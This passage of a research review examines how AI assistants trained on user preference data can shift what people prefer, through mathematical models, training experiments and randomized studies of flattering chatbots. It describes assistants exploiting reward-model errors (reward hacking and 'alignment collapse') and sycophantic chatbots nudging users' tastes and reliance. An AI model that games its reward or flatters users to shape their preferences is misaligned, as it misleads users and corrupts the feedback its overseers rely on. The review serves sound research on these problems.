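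In these equations, strong influence from a slow assistant makes recovery much slower but does not prevent it, so "trap" overstates the effect. Tomašev and colleagues prove that any one-time displacement eventually dies away. With the default learning rates, about 37 percent of the gap remained at α = 0.5 when the run ended, 120 steps after the change, compared with 6 percent at α = 0.1 and less than 1 percent without an assistant.

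Their extension to institutions is more worrying. In it, E also responds to what people value, at rate κ, because laws and customs follow public opinion. When assistants slow changes in people's values, they therefore slow E too. If κ equals w, E moves at half its independent speed without any assistant, at a third with λ = 0.1, and at a twelfth with λ = 0.01. Comparing people's values only with current norms would miss much of this effect, since the norms would have slowed down as well.

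Tomašev and colleagues prove that more influence from the assistant always increases the error and that the best amount is none, but this result depends on their assumptions. The assistant's estimate contains only the person's past, so it can only pull someone who is following a moving target backward. The equations don't include an assistant that helps people understand new circumstances. The model also defines E as the right place to be, though Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that real norms can move in harmful directions, such as when human rights protections erode, and that ties to earlier values might then protect people. Their proposed remedy lowers α and raises λ when someone is far from E. An assistant could do this only if it could measure that distance, which requires knowing what the person ought to value.

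The main model also has no overshoot, since the assistant may be out of date but never pushes beyond what its user wants. An extension comes closer by adding fixed, developer-chosen values that pull every assistant's estimate toward them at a rate separate from λ. Suppose two groups have E at +1 and −1, the developer's values are at 0, and people don't influence one another. If the developer's rate and λ are both 0.1, the groups settle at +0.5 and −0.5. Raising λ to 1 moves them to about +0.85 and −0.85. Fresh information helps here too, because it weakens the pull toward the developer's values. In the one-line model, by contrast, the overshoot persisted even when training used only the latest data.

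### Counting the same belief twice

Qiu and colleagues study factual beliefs, which can be wrong. In their model, several people and one AI system try to estimate an unknown number. In each round, every person takes a noisy measurement and adds it to a private record, whose average gets closer to the truth as measurements accumulate. Each person then tells the AI system an overall belief that combines their private record with the system's last answer. The system combines everyone's overall beliefs and sends the result back.

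Each belief has a level of confidence, and someone who combines two sources adds their confidence levels. That is correct for independent sources, but these aren't independent, because someone who has told the AI system what they think gets part of that opinion back in its answer and counts it as new evidence. They then report the combined belief with greater confidence, the system passes it on, and everyone counts it again.

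Whether the echo grows depends on trust. Let N be the number of participants, including the AI system, so that there are N − 1 people. Let λ₁ be the system's trust in each person and λ₂ each person's trust in the system. (Neither has anything to do with Tomašev and colleagues' λ.) If every person contributes one unit of confidence, the system receives (N − 1)λ₁ units and each person gets back (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. Below a threshold of

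(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ = 1

the echo fades with each circuit, and people's beliefs approach the truth. Above it the echo grows. At a value of 1.1 it becomes 117 times as strong after 50 circuits, while a private record grows by only one measurement per round. The errors in the earliest measurements therefore end up outweighing everything that people learn later. In 15 numerical runs at 0.9, beliefs converged toward the truth. At 1.1 every run settled on a false value.

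With 100 people, trust levels just above 0.1 in both directions are enough to pass the threshold. This result depends on the system becoming more confident with every additional person. If the system averages people's beliefs instead, so that λ₁ = 1/(N − 1), the number of people cancels out and the threshold becomes λ₂ = 1. Lock-in then requires people to trust the AI system more than their own evidence. Qiu and colleagues similarly note that people tend to discount opinions from larger groups, so a large N doesn't guarantee lock-in.

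In this model, keeping old records doesn't prevent lock-in. Everyone keeps every private measurement at full weight, but the overall beliefs they report already contain the system's influence. A developer's archive of preference data has the same weakness if most of its records come from people who were already using the assistant.

Keeping such records could even make matters worse. Suppose the AI system adds up all the reports it has ever received, rather than only the latest round, and treats each as independent evidence. Write g for (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. Under Qiu and colleagues' rule for adding confidence, total confidence would eventually grow in each round by a factor of

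(1 + √(1 + 4g)) / 2

which is above 1 for any positive g, so the safe region disappears. At g = 0.1, where the original echo would quickly fade, confidence now grows by about 9 percent a round. Reward models don't literally add up confidence in this way. More data give a more precise estimate of how often people choose A, and the assistant need not sound any surer as a result. The calculation does show why repeated judgments from influenced people shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

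Records from before anyone used the system avoid this problem, but only if they replace some of the newer reports. Adding a fixed batch of them leaves g unchanged, so at g = 1.1 the echo keeps growing and eventually outweighs them. If the developer also gives new reports 10% less weight, g falls to 0.99 and the echo fades. The benefit comes from giving influenced reports less weight, and a report's age matters only as a rough sign of whether it was influenced.

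Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language, separately from their analysis of real chats. A small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum, on topics such as population decline and the legacy of the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg. Another copy played a trusted authority that repeatedly summarized everyone's opinions, and the simulated people revised their views after each summary. On a scale where 0 and 1 are opposite positions, opinions on each of the four topics converged near 0.1 or 0.9. In the Ginsburg run, they started in two camps with an average near 0.5 and ended near 0.9.

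Some convergence is unsurprising when everyone consults the same source and nobody receives new evidence. But double counting alone doesn't explain the move to an extreme. People who overcounted a balanced set of opinions would become too confident of something near the middle. Something in the summaries, or in the way the simulated people revised their views, must have pushed them toward the extreme. Qiu and colleagues note that language models favor popular beliefs, which could have this effect. Because a language model played both the people and the authority, the simulation can't show whether real people would respond the same way.

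### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what each model allows to happen.

| Study | Independent drift | Push from the AI system | Old data in the model | Effect of keeping them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | None | Picking exaggerates the leading taste | Fixed examples from outside the loop | Enough of them prevent collapse |
| Tomašev and colleagues | Always worth following | None beyond the pull of the past | A running average of the person's own values | People adapt more slowly |
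| Qiu and colleagues | None, since the truth is fixed | An echo that grows if trust is high enough | Each person's private measurements | Lock-in can still happen |

Wei and colleagues model only the preference changes that the AI system causes, and leave outside influences to future work. An anchor can't hold back a worthwhile change in their model, because no such change ever occurs. Tomašev and colleagues' main model has the opposite problem. The latest information about a person is always the best guide, because the assistant never pushes anyone beyond their current values, and those values change only for good reasons. Each model's answer to whether old data help is therefore partly built into its assumptions.

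"Old data" also means different things in the two papers. Wei and colleagues' reference data do not change, like the fixed anchor in the one-line model. The running average in Tomašev and colleagues' model follows the person after a delay, like an exponential discount. A developer could act on both results by avoiding long delays in learning about users while keeping a fixed set of uninfluenced data in training. Whether the fixed set is worth keeping depends on how much overshoot and independent drift there is.

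Putting both forces into Tomašev and colleagues' equation for V gives a rough idea of the trade-off. Suppose the assistant learns instantly but overshoots by b in a direction unrelated to the movement of E, and fixed data from the starting point has weight k, as in the one-line model. The overshoot then moves people by αb/(w + αk), and they follow independent drift at only w/(w + αk) of its speed. With α = 0.1, w = 0.05 and no anchor, people end up 2b from where they would otherwise be, and they keep pace with E. An anchor of k = 0.25 reduces the displacement to 1.33b, but people then follow E at two thirds of its speed. As in the one-line model, the anchor reduces both kinds of change by the same proportion for any k.

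Over time, though, the anchor's benefit levels off, while its harm keeps growing for as long as E moves in the same direction. If b is 0.1, E moves by 0.002 per step, and a given distance is equally bad in either direction, the harm exceeds the benefit after about 130 steps. If E moves at a tenth of that speed, this takes about 1,030 steps. A developer could postpone that point by replacing the anchor with later judgments, but the assistant would already have influenced the people who made them.

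## Training experiments that keep or drop old data

When researchers train real models, they can measure how far training makes the assistant overshoot, whereas in the mathematical models the modeler chooses the amount. Most of these training experiments replace the human raters with an AI model that picks the better of two answers. This is less realistic, but it lets researchers control whether the rater's preferences change and know exactly what those preferences are at every point.

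### Discounting old judgments after tastes have changed

Son and colleagues tested their discounted form of DPO on data in which they had planted the drift themselves. The discount multiplies each record's usual penalty by

γ^(T − t − 1)

where t is the time step of the judgment, T is the present and γ is a number between 0 and 1. Judgments from the latest step keep full weight, and at γ = 1 the method is ordinary DPO. Two of the three language-model tests spread the data over 100 steps and used γ = 0.95, so a judgment lost half its weight about every 13.5 steps.

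To simulate a sudden change in preferences, the researchers used 10,000 comparisons in which one reward model, PairRM, chose the better answer up to a certain step and another, ArmoRM, chose from then on. They then trained the 7-billion-parameter language model Llama 2 and scored it by how often its implied scores agreed with ArmoRM on 500 new pairs. Discounting old comparisons matters most when the change is recent, because few comparisons then reflect the new preferences.

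| Change happens at step | Weight on the new taste, no discount | Weight on the new taste, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 50% | 93% |
| 66 | 35% | 84% |
| 81 | 20% | 65% |

The researchers also varied the share of pairs on which the two reward models disagreed, from 50 to 100 percent. When the change was recent and the models disagreed on nearly every pair, ordinary DPO learned the old preferences, and the discounted version beat it by as much as 20 percentage points. When the models disagreed on 70 percent of pairs or fewer, the two methods did about equally well. Even 70 percent is a very large change. In the cover-letter example, where support for praise rose from 50 to 73 percent, only 23 raters in 100 would have had to switch.

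Discounting also helped when the drift was gradual. In one test, the simulated rater moved from rewarding helpfulness to rewarding safety over the middle third of the period, and discounting raised accuracy by more than 10 points. In another, answers to questions about global issues shifted at a constant rate from typical American responses to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. The discounted models scored above 60 percent, while the undiscounted ones scored about 55 percent. Adding the date of each judgment to the prompt, to let the model learn the trend, made little difference. With no drift, discounted and ordinary DPO performed equally well.

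A developer might not do as well, because the researchers used the timing of the change to set the discount in the helpfulness-and-safety tests, and developers rarely know when tastes changed or whether they did. The formula was γ = 1 − ln(100)/(100 − step of the change). For a change at step 81, it gives 0.76, which leaves data from before the change with about 0.4 percent of the total weight. This is nearly the same as deleting the old data at exactly the right moment.

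In Son and colleagues' theory, the recommended discount is γ = 1 − √(B/(dT)), where d is the number of features that preferences depend on, T is the number of time steps, and B is an upper limit on how far preferences moved in total. In one of their simulations, with eight features and 100 steps, preferences rotated by 90 degrees, so B is about 3.1 and the recommended γ is about 0.94. The formula gives a steeper discount when preferences move more, regardless of why they moved.

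The scoring also doesn't depend on why preferences changed. Suppose that PairRM represented people's preferences before they had used an assistant, and ArmoRM represented the same people's preferences after a year of flattery. The results would be the same, and the discounted method would get the same credit for following the change caused by flattery. On pairs where the two reward models disagree, each point of accuracy gained on the new preferences is a point lost on the old ones, but the experiment counts only the gain. Son and colleagues say that they treat present preferences as the most important. That is a reasonable choice for a method meant to track drift from outside causes, but it means the test can't detect harm from following an AI-induced shift.

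The results do support the claim that recency weighting passes a change in preferences on to the next model, in real language models as well as in worked examples. The change was far from fully passed on, however, since accuracy on the opinion questions was little more than 60 percent. The experiments also did not include a second round in which people used the new model and gave new judgments.

A system with real users produced a similar result. *IceBreaker for Conversational Agents* (2026) describes a model that suggests opening messages for conversations, which its developers retrain on recent slices of user data, such as a single week. Versions trained on newer slices scored higher with the latest ranking model (the model that scores candidate messages), but their suggestions were less varied. The higher scores are partly a result of how the data was labeled. Each slice was labeled by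 the ranking model in use at the time, so the newest labels came from the model closest to the one used for scoring. The loss of variety is harder to explain this way, and the paper attributes it to the current ranking model's emphasis on a narrower set of interests.

### Old data when tastes never change

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* covers the opposite case, in which a simulated rater's preferences stay the same. In each of four rounds, the current assistant produced pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and a reward model with 7 billion parameters served as the rater and chose between them. The researchers fitted a much smaller reward model to those choices and then trained the assistant against it for 6,000 steps.

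The researchers compared three ways of handling the accumulated data. One used only the latest batch, which meant 1,000 comparisons by the fourth round. Another combined all the batches, for a total of 4,000 by that round. The third drew equally from every batch but kept the total at 1,000, so by the fourth round it used about 250 from each. Every round in this comparison restarted the assistant from the original model.

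The curves show how highly the rater scored the assistant's answers as the assistant's Kullback–Leibler distance from the original model increased. In the first round, scores fell below zero once the distance passed about 200. By the fourth round, they stayed positive at large distances under all three treatments. Joining all the batches gave the highest scores, especially at distances between 50 and 200. The constant-size sample came second, slightly ahead of the latest batch alone. The order was already the same in the second round.

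The constant-size sample separates the effect of the data's age from the effect of its amount. It had as many comparisons as the latest batch and differed only in that three quarters of them were older, which helped a little. The full pool had the same mix of ages but four times as many comparisons, and it helped more. So most of the benefit of keeping old data came from having more data. Even the small advantage of the constant-size sample is uncertain, because the researchers ran the latest-batch condition only four times, compared with eight for the others. They didn't test 4,000 fresh comparisons, which would have shown whether a developer could discard the old ones and buy replacements.

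When a rater's preferences never change, old judgments are just more samples of the same preferences. They help only by adding statistical information, so the experiment can't show whether old data limits shifts in people's preferences. It does provide a baseline. If old data also protected against AI-induced shifts, the mixed sample's advantage over the latest batch should be larger when raters' preferences can change.

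Restarting the assistant mattered at least as much as the choice of data. In another condition, the researchers used the constant-size sample but continued training the previous round's assistant. It exploited the reward model again in the second round and never recovered, with average scores no higher than zero in the last two rounds. With the same kind of sample and a fresh start each time, the assistant improved in every round. Keeping old judgments therefore did not correct a fault carried forward in the model's weights. A compromise, which started each round from a blend of the previous round's initial and final assistants, improved steadily on average, but its worst runs did not recover.

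### A reward model that shifts while the rater stays the same

Such faults can also build up between the assistant and the reward model. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) start from a reward model that scores some kinds of poor answers too highly. The assistant learns to produce those answers, which then fill the next batch of comparisons used to train the reward model. Gauthier and colleagues argue that retraining on such a batch can reinforce the errors that the assistant is exploiting, an outcome they call alignment collapse.

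One would expect retraining to expose an overrated answer, since the rater gets to judge it. The theory agrees for a single answer. If r is the answer's current score and U its true value to the rater, a small step of retraining on that answer changes its score by roughly

−η × (r − U) × G

where η is the size of the training step and G measures how strongly the answer's score responds to changes in the reward model. An overrated answer loses score and an underrated one gains. Ordinary training ignores this and pursues the current score, which may be about to fall.

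The remedy, which Gauthier and colleagues call foresighted policy optimization, adds a multiple of the expected change to the score while the assistant is training. Suppose one answer scores 2 but has a true value of 1, and another has a score and true value of 1.5. Ordinary training favors the first. If the correction subtracts 0.6 for each point of overrating, the first answer's score drops to 1.4 and training favors the second. Nobody knows the true values, so a practical version estimates the error from how scores changed between the last two versions of the reward model.

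The researchers first tried the method in a simulation where the true values were known. The model chose a point in a ten-dimensional space instead of writing text, and the rater's satisfaction peaked sharply at one location. The reward model learned from the 50 most recent samples, and each round added five, so each sample was dropped after ten rounds. Under ordinary training, the model approached the peak and then drifted away. With the correction, which used the true values here, it settled on the peak. Gauthier and colleagues varied the window size and the reward model's capacity, and concluded that collapse is particularly likely when the reward model is too simple to represent what the rater wants.

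The language-model test used an assistant with 1 billion parameters and a frozen model of the same size to rate its answers. In each of 500 rounds, the assistant generated eight candidate answers and trained on the highest-scoring one, with or without the correction. After training, a separate AI judge compared the models on 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The version that used the rater to calculate the correction beat ordinary training by 440 to 256, with 121 ties. The practical version won by 242 to 201, with 374 ties.

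The second result is weak. Its reported p-value of 0.029 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give 0.057. The version with access to the rater also beat the practical version by 446 to 232, a wider margin than its win over ordinary training, which would be surprising if the practical version really improved on ordinary training. The experiment is good evidence that accurate information about the reward model's errors helps, but much weaker evidence that developers can get the same benefit without that information.

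In the feedback loop, the assistant and the reward model can change together from round to round even though the raters have not. A developer who watched only the reward model could mistake this for preference drift. The low accuracy of older reward models in *CharacterFlywheel* raises the same question of whether preferences changed. Their accuracy was 55 to 60 percent in static chats but only 50 to 55 percent in interactive ones, and a general change in taste should have affected both kinds of data. The paper attributes the difference to the changing course of interactive conversations, which suggests that it came more from the answers than from the people judging them.

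Neither of Gauthier and colleagues' tests let the rater adapt. If real people adapted to the overrated answers, the reward model's errors would start a shift toward those answers and people's adaptation would preserve it. In the one-line model, this is an overshoot b that is initially unrelated to human change.

### What model collapse can and can't explain

Model collapse is the loss of information that occurs when generative models train on the output of earlier models. Gauthier and colleagues compare their result to it. Studies of model collapse usually find that errors grow if each generation's data replace the previous generation's, and stay bounded if the data accumulate. This seems to favor keeping old data, though it may not settle the question.

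Suppose a model estimates an average whose true value is 0 from 100 readings with a standard deviation of 1. Its typical error is 0.1. If each later model trains only on 100 new readings scattered around the previous model's estimate, its estimate contains that model's error plus a new one, and the typical error reaches 0.71 after 50 generations. If each model instead trains on all the readings so far, every new batch has a smaller effect than the last. The typical error is then 0.13 after 50 generations and never exceeds about that, however many follow.

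Work from 2026 qualifies both halves of this finding. Hardt's analysis of accumulated data showed that the averaging that keeps new errors small also makes an early mistake very slow to correct. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, found that replacing old data seldom strengthens a trait. They gave a language model a trait, such as superstitious optimism or a mystical tone, and then repeatedly trained a fresh copy of the original model on only the latest version's output. With enough data, the trait persisted for at least 20 generations without growing. It grew in some runs with little data, but this growth was fragile. In one setting, the optimism grew stronger with 24 initial examples but faded almost to nothing with 26. In a variant that used free-form documents, the trait rose by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in only 12 of 270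 trials.

The analogy fails for a more basic reason, which is that people's preferences can change. In the calculation, only the first 100 readings come from the real source, so a model that stays close to them stays close to the truth. An old preference judgment records what somebody wanted at the time, and if that person has since changed their mind for good reasons, staying close to it is a mistake. Model collapse is a reason to protect original data when the thing being learned is fixed, as it was for the simulated rater in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, but it can't show that people's earlier preferences are the right target.

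### Raters who move toward the assistant

None of the experiments so far had raters whose tastes responded to the assistant. Roe and colleagues came closer in a set of DPO runs meant to represent users who consistently prefer a model's more recent output. In every cycle, they took the chosen answers from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original. Each cycle used only newly generated pairs and kept no old preference data.

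The trait often kept growing when each cycle continued from the previous model, and some runs ended at an extreme. In runs that restarted each cycle from the original model, the trait mostly held steady or faded. It grew under only one combination of settings in those runs, and that growth stopped after the second cycle.

A rough calculation suggests why the starting point matters so much. Suppose the original model's level of the trait is 0, the first altered model's is 1, and each cycle moves a model by half the difference between the chosen and rejected answers. A model that restarts from 0 each cycle reaches 0.5 and then 0.25, while one that continues from its previous level reaches 1.5 and then 2.25. The data push both models in the same direction, but only the second model accumulates the changes.

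Deleting old judgments did not by itself amplify the trait when training restarted from the original model. The restart may not fully explain this, however. Roe and colleagues used each cycle's starting point as DPO's reference model, so the reference changed with the model in the continuing runs but stayed fixed in the restarted runs. A fixed reference might also have limited amplification in the continuing runs.

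The imagined users are also extreme, because they always prefer the latest model's answer, however strongly it shows the trait. Roe and colleagues acknowledge that real people might tire of the trait. Every run also discarded the old judgments, so the experiments didn't test the effect of keeping them.

A more direct test would vary both how the rater's preferences change and how training handles old data. The simulated rater could judge answers by their general quality plus a preference h for some trait, such as warmth. In one group of runs h would stay fixed, in another it would drift for outside reasons, and in a third it would move a fifth of the way toward the assistant's level of that trait after every round. Within each group, runs would train on the latest batch alone, on an equal sample from all batches, or on a mixture in which the original batch keeps a permanent share. All three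 datasets should be the same size, because the fixed-rater experiment showed that the benefit of having more data can easily be mistaken for a benefit of the data's age. Half the runs would restart from the original model each round, and half would continue from the previous round's model.

The runs with a fixed h would measure the overshoot directly. Researchers could also run the same simulated raters without an assistant and measure the AI-induced shift as the difference between the two runs, which nobody can do with a real person. They should then score each assistant against what the raters currently want and against what they would have wanted without it. If an assistant trained on the latest batch scored well on the first measure and steadily worse on the second, that would show the loop occurring.

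Such an experiment would need many rounds. In the one-line model, with an overshoot of 0.1 and people moving a fifth of the way toward the assistant, h reaches 0.080 after four rounds without old data and 0.074 with an anchor of 0.25. No realistic experiment would detect that difference. After 20 rounds, h reaches 0.40 without old data and 0.26 with the anchor. The computing time is manageable for small models. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* reports about 35 hours on one Nvidia A100 chip for four rounds, plus 18 hours of scoring. At that rate, 20 rounds of all 18 combinations, with eight repetitions each, would take about 38,000 chip-hours, or less than a month on 64 chips.

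Simulated raters would be the hardest part to get right. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared simulated users with real people and found that the simulated users were more sycophantic, differed less from one another, and showed different patterns of feedback over a conversation. An experiment that relies on such raters could exaggerate how easily a whole population follows an assistant. The figure of a fifth is also arbitrary, and only experiments on people can supply a realistic value.

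## Experiments on whether using AI changes what people prefer

Real people might move toward an assistant much more slowly than in the one-line model, or tire of its habits and move away from it. Researchers can check this by randomly giving people different AI systems, or none, and comparing what they prefer afterward. Such experiments test the argument's first two claims, that using an assistant changes what raters prefer and that the change shows up in new judgments.

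"Preference" can mean several things here. Someone who has had an assistant comment on their cover letters for a few months may have come to like the assistant and now ask it instead of a friend. They may have come to believe that employers want enthusiasm in a cover letter. Or they may now pick the praising answer over the critical one when shown both. Only this last change enters preference data directly. The other two might lead to it, but someone who likes an assistant can still want blunt criticism from it.

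Most recent experiments measure how much people like AI, and some measure their opinions or decisions. No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to use an assistant and then tested whether they choose differently between the same pairs of answers.

### Turning to AI instead of people

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) found the largest effect in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*. In two experiments, participants first chose whether to share a recent emotional experience with a chatbot or a stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a five-minute text conversation with one or the other, regardless of their choice. Among the 944 people analyzed, 70.1 percent of those who had talked to the chatbot then chose AI for a future conversation, compared with 45.5 percent of those who had talked to a person.

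Most of the 25-point gap comes from people who talked to a stranger and became more willing to do it again, so it is weaker evidence that using AI creates a taste for it than its size suggests. Among participants who got the chatbot, 67.7 percent had wanted AI from the start, and that share rose by only about two points. Among those who got a person, the share fell by 17 points from 62.2 percent. They also rated the stranger as much less judgmental than they had expected, which fits this explanation. Using the chatbot did have some effect, because among people who had first wanted a person, those who got the chatbot were more likely to choose AI afterward than those who got a person. Participants made all these choices minutes after the conversation, so we can't tell from them whether either change lasted.

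The same paper includes a study with OpenAI in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their own choosing. Before and after the study, participants answered separate questions about whether they would choose to discuss personal issues with AI and with a human. Overall, the share choosing AI rose from 25.4 to 31.9 percent, while the share choosing a human fell from 82.1 to 76.5 percent.

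| Topic of the daily conversations | Chose AI before | Chose AI after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | +11.6 points |
| Participant's own choice | 24.9% | 34.4% | +9.5 points |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | −1.2 points |

This is better evidence of an AI-induced shift, even though no group went without AI. A general trend in public attitudes, or familiarity with ChatGPT from using it every day, should have affected all three groups, but only the groups free to discuss personal matters changed much.

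Dropouts and exclusions may have upset the random assignment. Fewer than four in ten of the 2,539 people who enrolled remained in the analysis, and the groups started 11 points apart, which chance would seldom produce with roughly 330 people in each. However, Shi and colleagues adjusted for people's initial answers, and the gap widened over the month, when an accidental difference should have narrowed. The final survey came at the end of the 28 days, so it doesn't show how long the shift lasts without daily conversations.

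Shi and colleagues also looked for features of the conversations that predicted the shift. The odds of choosing AI at the end were 1.98 times as high for each standard deviation increase in how often the chatbot validated a person's feelings. If validation causes the shift, an assistant trained to please its raters could increase it by validating more. But the researchers did not randomly assign the amount of validation, so people who were already warming to the chatbot may have confided in it more and drawn out more validation.

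Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to a flattering chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it over three weeks about personal dilemmas, many of which involved questionable plans such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Each week, participants rated how inclined they were to seek advice from their chatbot and from people close to them. On a seven-point scale, participants' preference for people over their chatbot was 0.37 points smaller with the flattering chatbot than with the neutral one, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. The difference appeared early and lasted all three weeks.

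This difference in ratings may reflect tastes participants already had rather than a change in preference. Participants rated their own chatbot, and someone who had always liked flattery would have rated a flattering chatbot higher than a neutral one. The difference appeared early, which fits this explanation better than a taste that builds up with use. The group without a chatbot can't show which explanation is right, because its members had no assigned chatbot to rate and completed only the first and last surveys.

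The study did find one difference outside the conversations. People with the flattering chatbot reported slightly lower satisfaction with their real social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent no less time with others. This is closer to what the feedback loop requires, because it suggests that the chatbot changed people's standard for something other than the chatbot itself. It does not show whether their standard for another assistant's answers would also change.

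Repeated use may increase people's regard for AI whatever its style. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people sought relationship advice from a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The researchers randomly assigned them to a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations, one that knew their answers to a long survey, or one with no personal information. In all three groups, feelings of closeness to the chatbot rose by 0.15 points per session, from around 4, and ratings of its usefulness rose by 0.14. Participants also reported being more willing to take its advice over the five days. Personalization had little effect on most of these measures.

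Since everyone used a chatbot, the experiment can't separate the effect of using it from the effect of answering the same survey five times or discussing a different topic each day. It does provide evidence about personalization. People who had used a personalized chatbot were slightly less willing than the others to say that seeking advice from chatbots is acceptable, although personalization might have been expected to speed up any change in preferences.

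### Growing tired of a style, or used to it

The feedback loop depends more on whether people come to want more of what their assistant already does than on whether they like AI in general. The best evidence comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), a four-week trial with 2,028 UK adults. The researchers made five versions of one language model, from cold and formal to very warm and friendly, by adding different amounts of the same adjustment to its internal activity. They randomly assigned each participant to one version for a short conversation every weekday. After each conversation, participants rated how engaging the chatbot was on a scale from 0 to 100.

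In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points higher than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19. People with cold chatbots came to like what their assistant did, as in the one-line model, but people with warm ones seem to have come to like it less.

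Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences, which developers usually train on, overestimate how much people will like a warm assistant in the long run. If so, the usual worry about recency weighting is backward for this trait, because newer judgments from experienced users would correct the exaggerated appeal of warmth in old judgments from people new to chatbots.

However, a rating can fall without any change in what people would choose. Someone who has used a warm chatbot for a month may come to see warmth as normal and stop giving extra points for it. If shown a warm and a cold answer together, the same person might choose the warm one more firmly than before, because the cold one now seems rude. Similarly, voters on Chatbot Arena increasingly called both answers bad while their choices between the two stayed fairly steady. Each participant in the trial rated only one version,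 so the results are consistent with either a weaker preference for warmth or a higher standard for it.

Other measures from the trial make it less likely that the taste simply faded. Participants with warm chatbots reported 6 points more sadness on average when conversations ended, and this difference grew over the month. Kirk and colleagues describe the pattern as wanting something more while liking it less. Preference data record which answer people like when they see it, so they might not show a growing attachment of this kind at all, though usage figures would.

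Two other experiments asked people to choose between chatbot styles, and their results appear to conflict. In a separate study of 500 people, Ibrahim and colleagues had each participant try a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot for three turns each. Asked which they would like to continue with, 54.6 percent chose the flattering one, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance. Their main reasons were that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to.

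Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found no such preference for flattery. Their 1,510 US participants discussed a series of decisions with chatbots that were either about as flattering as ordinary products or deliberately more flattering. After each chat, participants chose whether a later conversation should use the same chatbot or a different one. To make the choice matter, the researchers carried it out for a random 1 percent of participants. People asked for the same chatbot 65 percent of the time, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to do so when it was the more flattering one. That difference could be due to chance, but the estimate is precise enough to rule out a strong demand for extra flattery. By comparison, participants were 5.6 points more likely to ask for the same chatbot when it ran on GPT-5.2 than on the older GPT-4o.

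The results are compatible because the experiments began from different levels of flattery. Ibrahim and colleagues compared a flattering chatbot with one stripped of all flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary chatbot, which was already flattering, with an exaggeratedly flattering one. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, too, moderately warm versions were more appealing than very warm ones. People seem to like some warmth and affirmation but to lose interest or object when there is more.

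If people had a fixed level of flattery they liked most, it would limit the feedback loop. An assistant that exceeded that level would start losing comparisons, and the next round of training would make it flatter less. The loop could still continue if regular use changed the level people liked most. Neither choice experiment can show whether this happens, because neither gave people weeks of exposure before asking them to choose.

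### Opinions and decisions

Research on whether AI models change opinions on other matters has a longer history. An influential early study, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch et al., 2023), asked about 1,500 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them a writing assistant that favored one side. Those people argued for that side more often and agreed with it more in a survey afterward.

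In that experiment, the researchers chose which way the assistant would lean. An assistant trained on preference data would be more likely to lean the way its user already does, so one might expect it to make people more extreme. Conlon and Schwardmann tested this in the main part of their experiment with 30 kinds of decision, such as how to invest money, how much to give a stranger and whether to support a policy that raises both incomes and inflation. Participants said which way they were leaning on ten of these. For each decision, they were then randomly assigned to have no chat, a chat with an ordinary chatbot or a chat with an extra flattering one before making their final choice.

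Of the arguments the ordinary chatbot raised, 62 percent supported the participant's initial leaning, but it still moved people away from that leaning. Without a chat, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 1.03 standard deviations apart, and a chat reduced the distance by 0.22, or about a fifth. The extra flattering chatbot had no clear effect compared with no chat. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82 percent expected flattery to drive people further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot's useful information outweighed its flattery. People who used the chatbot also made smaller errors on problems with a correct answer.

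Some decisions involved no chat, so the change can be measured against what people would have done without the AI. But people decided within minutes of the conversation, so the experiment can't show that the change lasted. The effect was similar in the first five decisions and the last five, so it didn't build up over the hour. Political opinions may behave differently. As Conlon and Schwardmann summarize it, a 2025 study by Rathje and colleagues found that standard models had no effect on attitudes to four divisive issues, while models built to flatter or to disagree sometimes shifted them.

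If raters favor answers that agree with them, a change in their opinions can affect preference data. For example, someone persuaded by a chatbot to care more about inflation may start to prefer answers about the economy that stress it. This would affect their comparisons on that topic, but probably not whether they prefer praise or criticism of a cover letter.

### The comparison that nobody has made

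| Study | What the researchers varied at random | Length | What they measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, two experiments | Chatbot or human stranger | 5 minutes | Whom people would choose next time |
| Shi and colleagues, with OpenAI | Topic of conversation | 28 days | Whom people would choose for personal issues |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Flattering, neutral, challenging or no chatbot | 3 weeks | Advice from the chatbot or from close others |
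| Akbulut and colleagues | Kind of personalization | 5 days | Closeness, usefulness, taking advice |
| Kirk and colleagues | Warmth of the chatbot | 4 weeks | Ratings of the person's own chatbot |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | No chat, ordinary chatbot or extra flattery | About an hour | Decisions, and keeping the same chatbot |

None of these experiments estimates the fraction in the one-line model. That would require measuring the assistant's behavior and people's choices on the same scale, before and after use. Ibrahim and colleagues ran both halves of a suitable experiment, but on different people. If the participants in their three-week study had finished by all choosing between the same flattering and neutral answers, a difference between the groups would have been an AI-induced shift of the kind that enters preference data. A second test some weeks later would have shown whether the shift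 lasted.

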